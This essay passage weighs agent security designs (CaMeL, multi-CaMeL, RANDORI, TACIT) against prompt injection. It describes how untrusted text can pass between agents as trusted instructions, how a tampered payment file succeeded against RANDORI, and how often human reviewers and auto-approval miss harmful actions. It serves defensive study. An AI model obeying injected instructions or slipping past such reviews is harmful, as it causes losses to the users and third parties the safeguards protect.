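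The drawback is that the planner has to write its program before it sees the material. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent divided among specialised agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models therefore seem to lose less from the restriction, but a drop of 13 points is still large.

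They also found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. One agent can copy untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then treats the text as trusted. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. In a separate set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it and to zero with the extension. The extension reduced the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

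Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules based on its labels. Adding such rules can greatly reduce the share of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested this in *The LLMbda Calculus* on 16 simulated banking tasks, running each three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of the runs with the rules off and 38% with them on.

Their own agent, RANDORI, completed 75% with its rules always on. It first runs its program in a simulated bank account, so it can correct mistakes before it touches real data. Its planner can also decide in advance to trust particular data for a particular purpose. Across three models, RANDORI resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the attacker had changed a file, and the user asked the agent to make whatever payment the file described. Separating data from instructions can't help much when the user has told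 the agent to follow the data.

RANDORI is the strongest successor here because it kept most of CaMeL's protection while losing less function. Garby and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that the underlying language enforces its rules on data, except where the planner makes exceptions or where whether a program finishes reveals some information. But the test covered only 16 tasks, and the uncertainty ranges for 38% and 75% overlap. The agent hasn't yet been tested in the other AgentDojo settings.

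These designs also fit some jobs better than others. An agent fixing the discount bug has to read an error message before it can decide which file to open, so a planner that can't see the message has to guess. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, which avoids this by letting the agent read ordinary material while hiding secret data from it. A compiler checks each program the agent writes before the program runs. An agent solved 41.7% of a set of real coding problems with TACIT and 43.3% without it, and did slightly better with TACIT on customer service tasks. However, with one of the two models tested, the TACIT agent completed fewer AgentDojo tasks in all four settings than CaMeL did in its published results.

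### A worked example

A simple formula puts time and risk on the same scale:

net hours = *H* − *S* − *C* − *p* × *m* × *L*

*H* is the human work the agent replaces, *S* the time to specify the task and *C* the time spent checking, all in hours. The chance that the agent attempts a harmful action is *p*, the chance that the action gets past the safeguards is *m*, and the resulting loss in hours is *L*.

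Suppose a task replaces four hours of work, takes 15 minutes to specify and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful action. These values, and those in the table, are invented:

| Arrangement | *C* | *m* | Net hours if *L* = 500 | Net hours if *L* = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step approval | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| Unattended | 0.25 | 1 | 3.0 | −1.5 |
| Sandbox with backups | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

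For per-step approval with a possible loss of 500 hours, the calculation is 4 − 0.25 − 1.5 − (0.001 × 0.5 × 500) = 2.0. The other results follow in the same way.

Running the agent unattended beats per-step approval if the possible loss is below 2,500 hours, but it beats the sandbox only if the possible loss is below about 263 hours. A developer building a throwaway prototype could therefore reasonably skip the sandbox, but one whose agent can reach the shop's order records should use it.

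The assumption that a person catches half of harmful actions is generous. If people miss 86%, as in Anthropic's study, per-step approval yields about −2.1 hours at the higher loss, which is worse than no supervision. Auto mode with 15 minutes of checking would yield 2.95 hours if it missed 11% of harmful actions, 2.65 if it missed 17% and −0.55 if it missed 81%. These miss rates come from different tests, so a company would need to know which test most resembles its work before relying on auto mode alone.

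The sandbox's advantage also depends on how often the company uses it. If setup takes ten hours, it adds six minutes to each task when spread over 100 tasks, but two hours to each when spread over only five. With only five tasks, the sandbox does worse than per-step approval at the lower loss.

The formula leaves out harm to third parties. If an agent leaks the web shop's customer list, the customers bear much of the loss, and the shop's owner may not count it in *L*. The formula also turns a tiny chance of a ruinous loss into a small average loss, although losing 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of one person's work, could close a small company. It assumes that the four hours of work were worth doing and that the safeguard never blocks anything useful. *p* isn't fixed either, because repeated attacks can raise it and restricted credentials can lower it by making some harmful actions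 impossible.

### The leverage ratio

In *Leverage Laws*, Loosmore (2026) proposes a related measure, which divides the human work an agent displaces by the time a person spends planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. In the example, this is *H* / (*S* + *C*), or 2.3 for per-step approval, 5.3 for the sandbox and 8 for unattended work.

The leverage ratio has no term for harm, so unattended work scores highest however large the possible loss. Loosmore assumes that the task succeeds and lists failure as an open problem. A small task can also produce a high ratio. An agent that replaces one hour of work for six minutes of effort has a leverage of 10 but saves only 54 minutes. Replacing 40 hours of work for ten hours of effort saves 30 hours, at a leverage of 4.

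Loosmore argues that a person has to supply the information a task requires sooner or later, so a vague request saves time at the start but takes more time later in questions or review. Loosmore expects questions and human review to shrink towards zero as agents share more context with their users and automated checks improve, though some planning will always remain. Today's automated checks miss enough problems that review seems unlikely to disappear soon.

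Loosmore's paper, published in April 2026, contains no measurements and does not test its framework. Loosmore suggests an experiment in which the same people do closely matched tasks, dictating their instructions for some and getting clearer displays of the agent's work for others. Under the framework, dictation should save more time in planning, and better displays should save more in review. If both saved about the same proportion of time at every stage, that part of the framework would be wrong.
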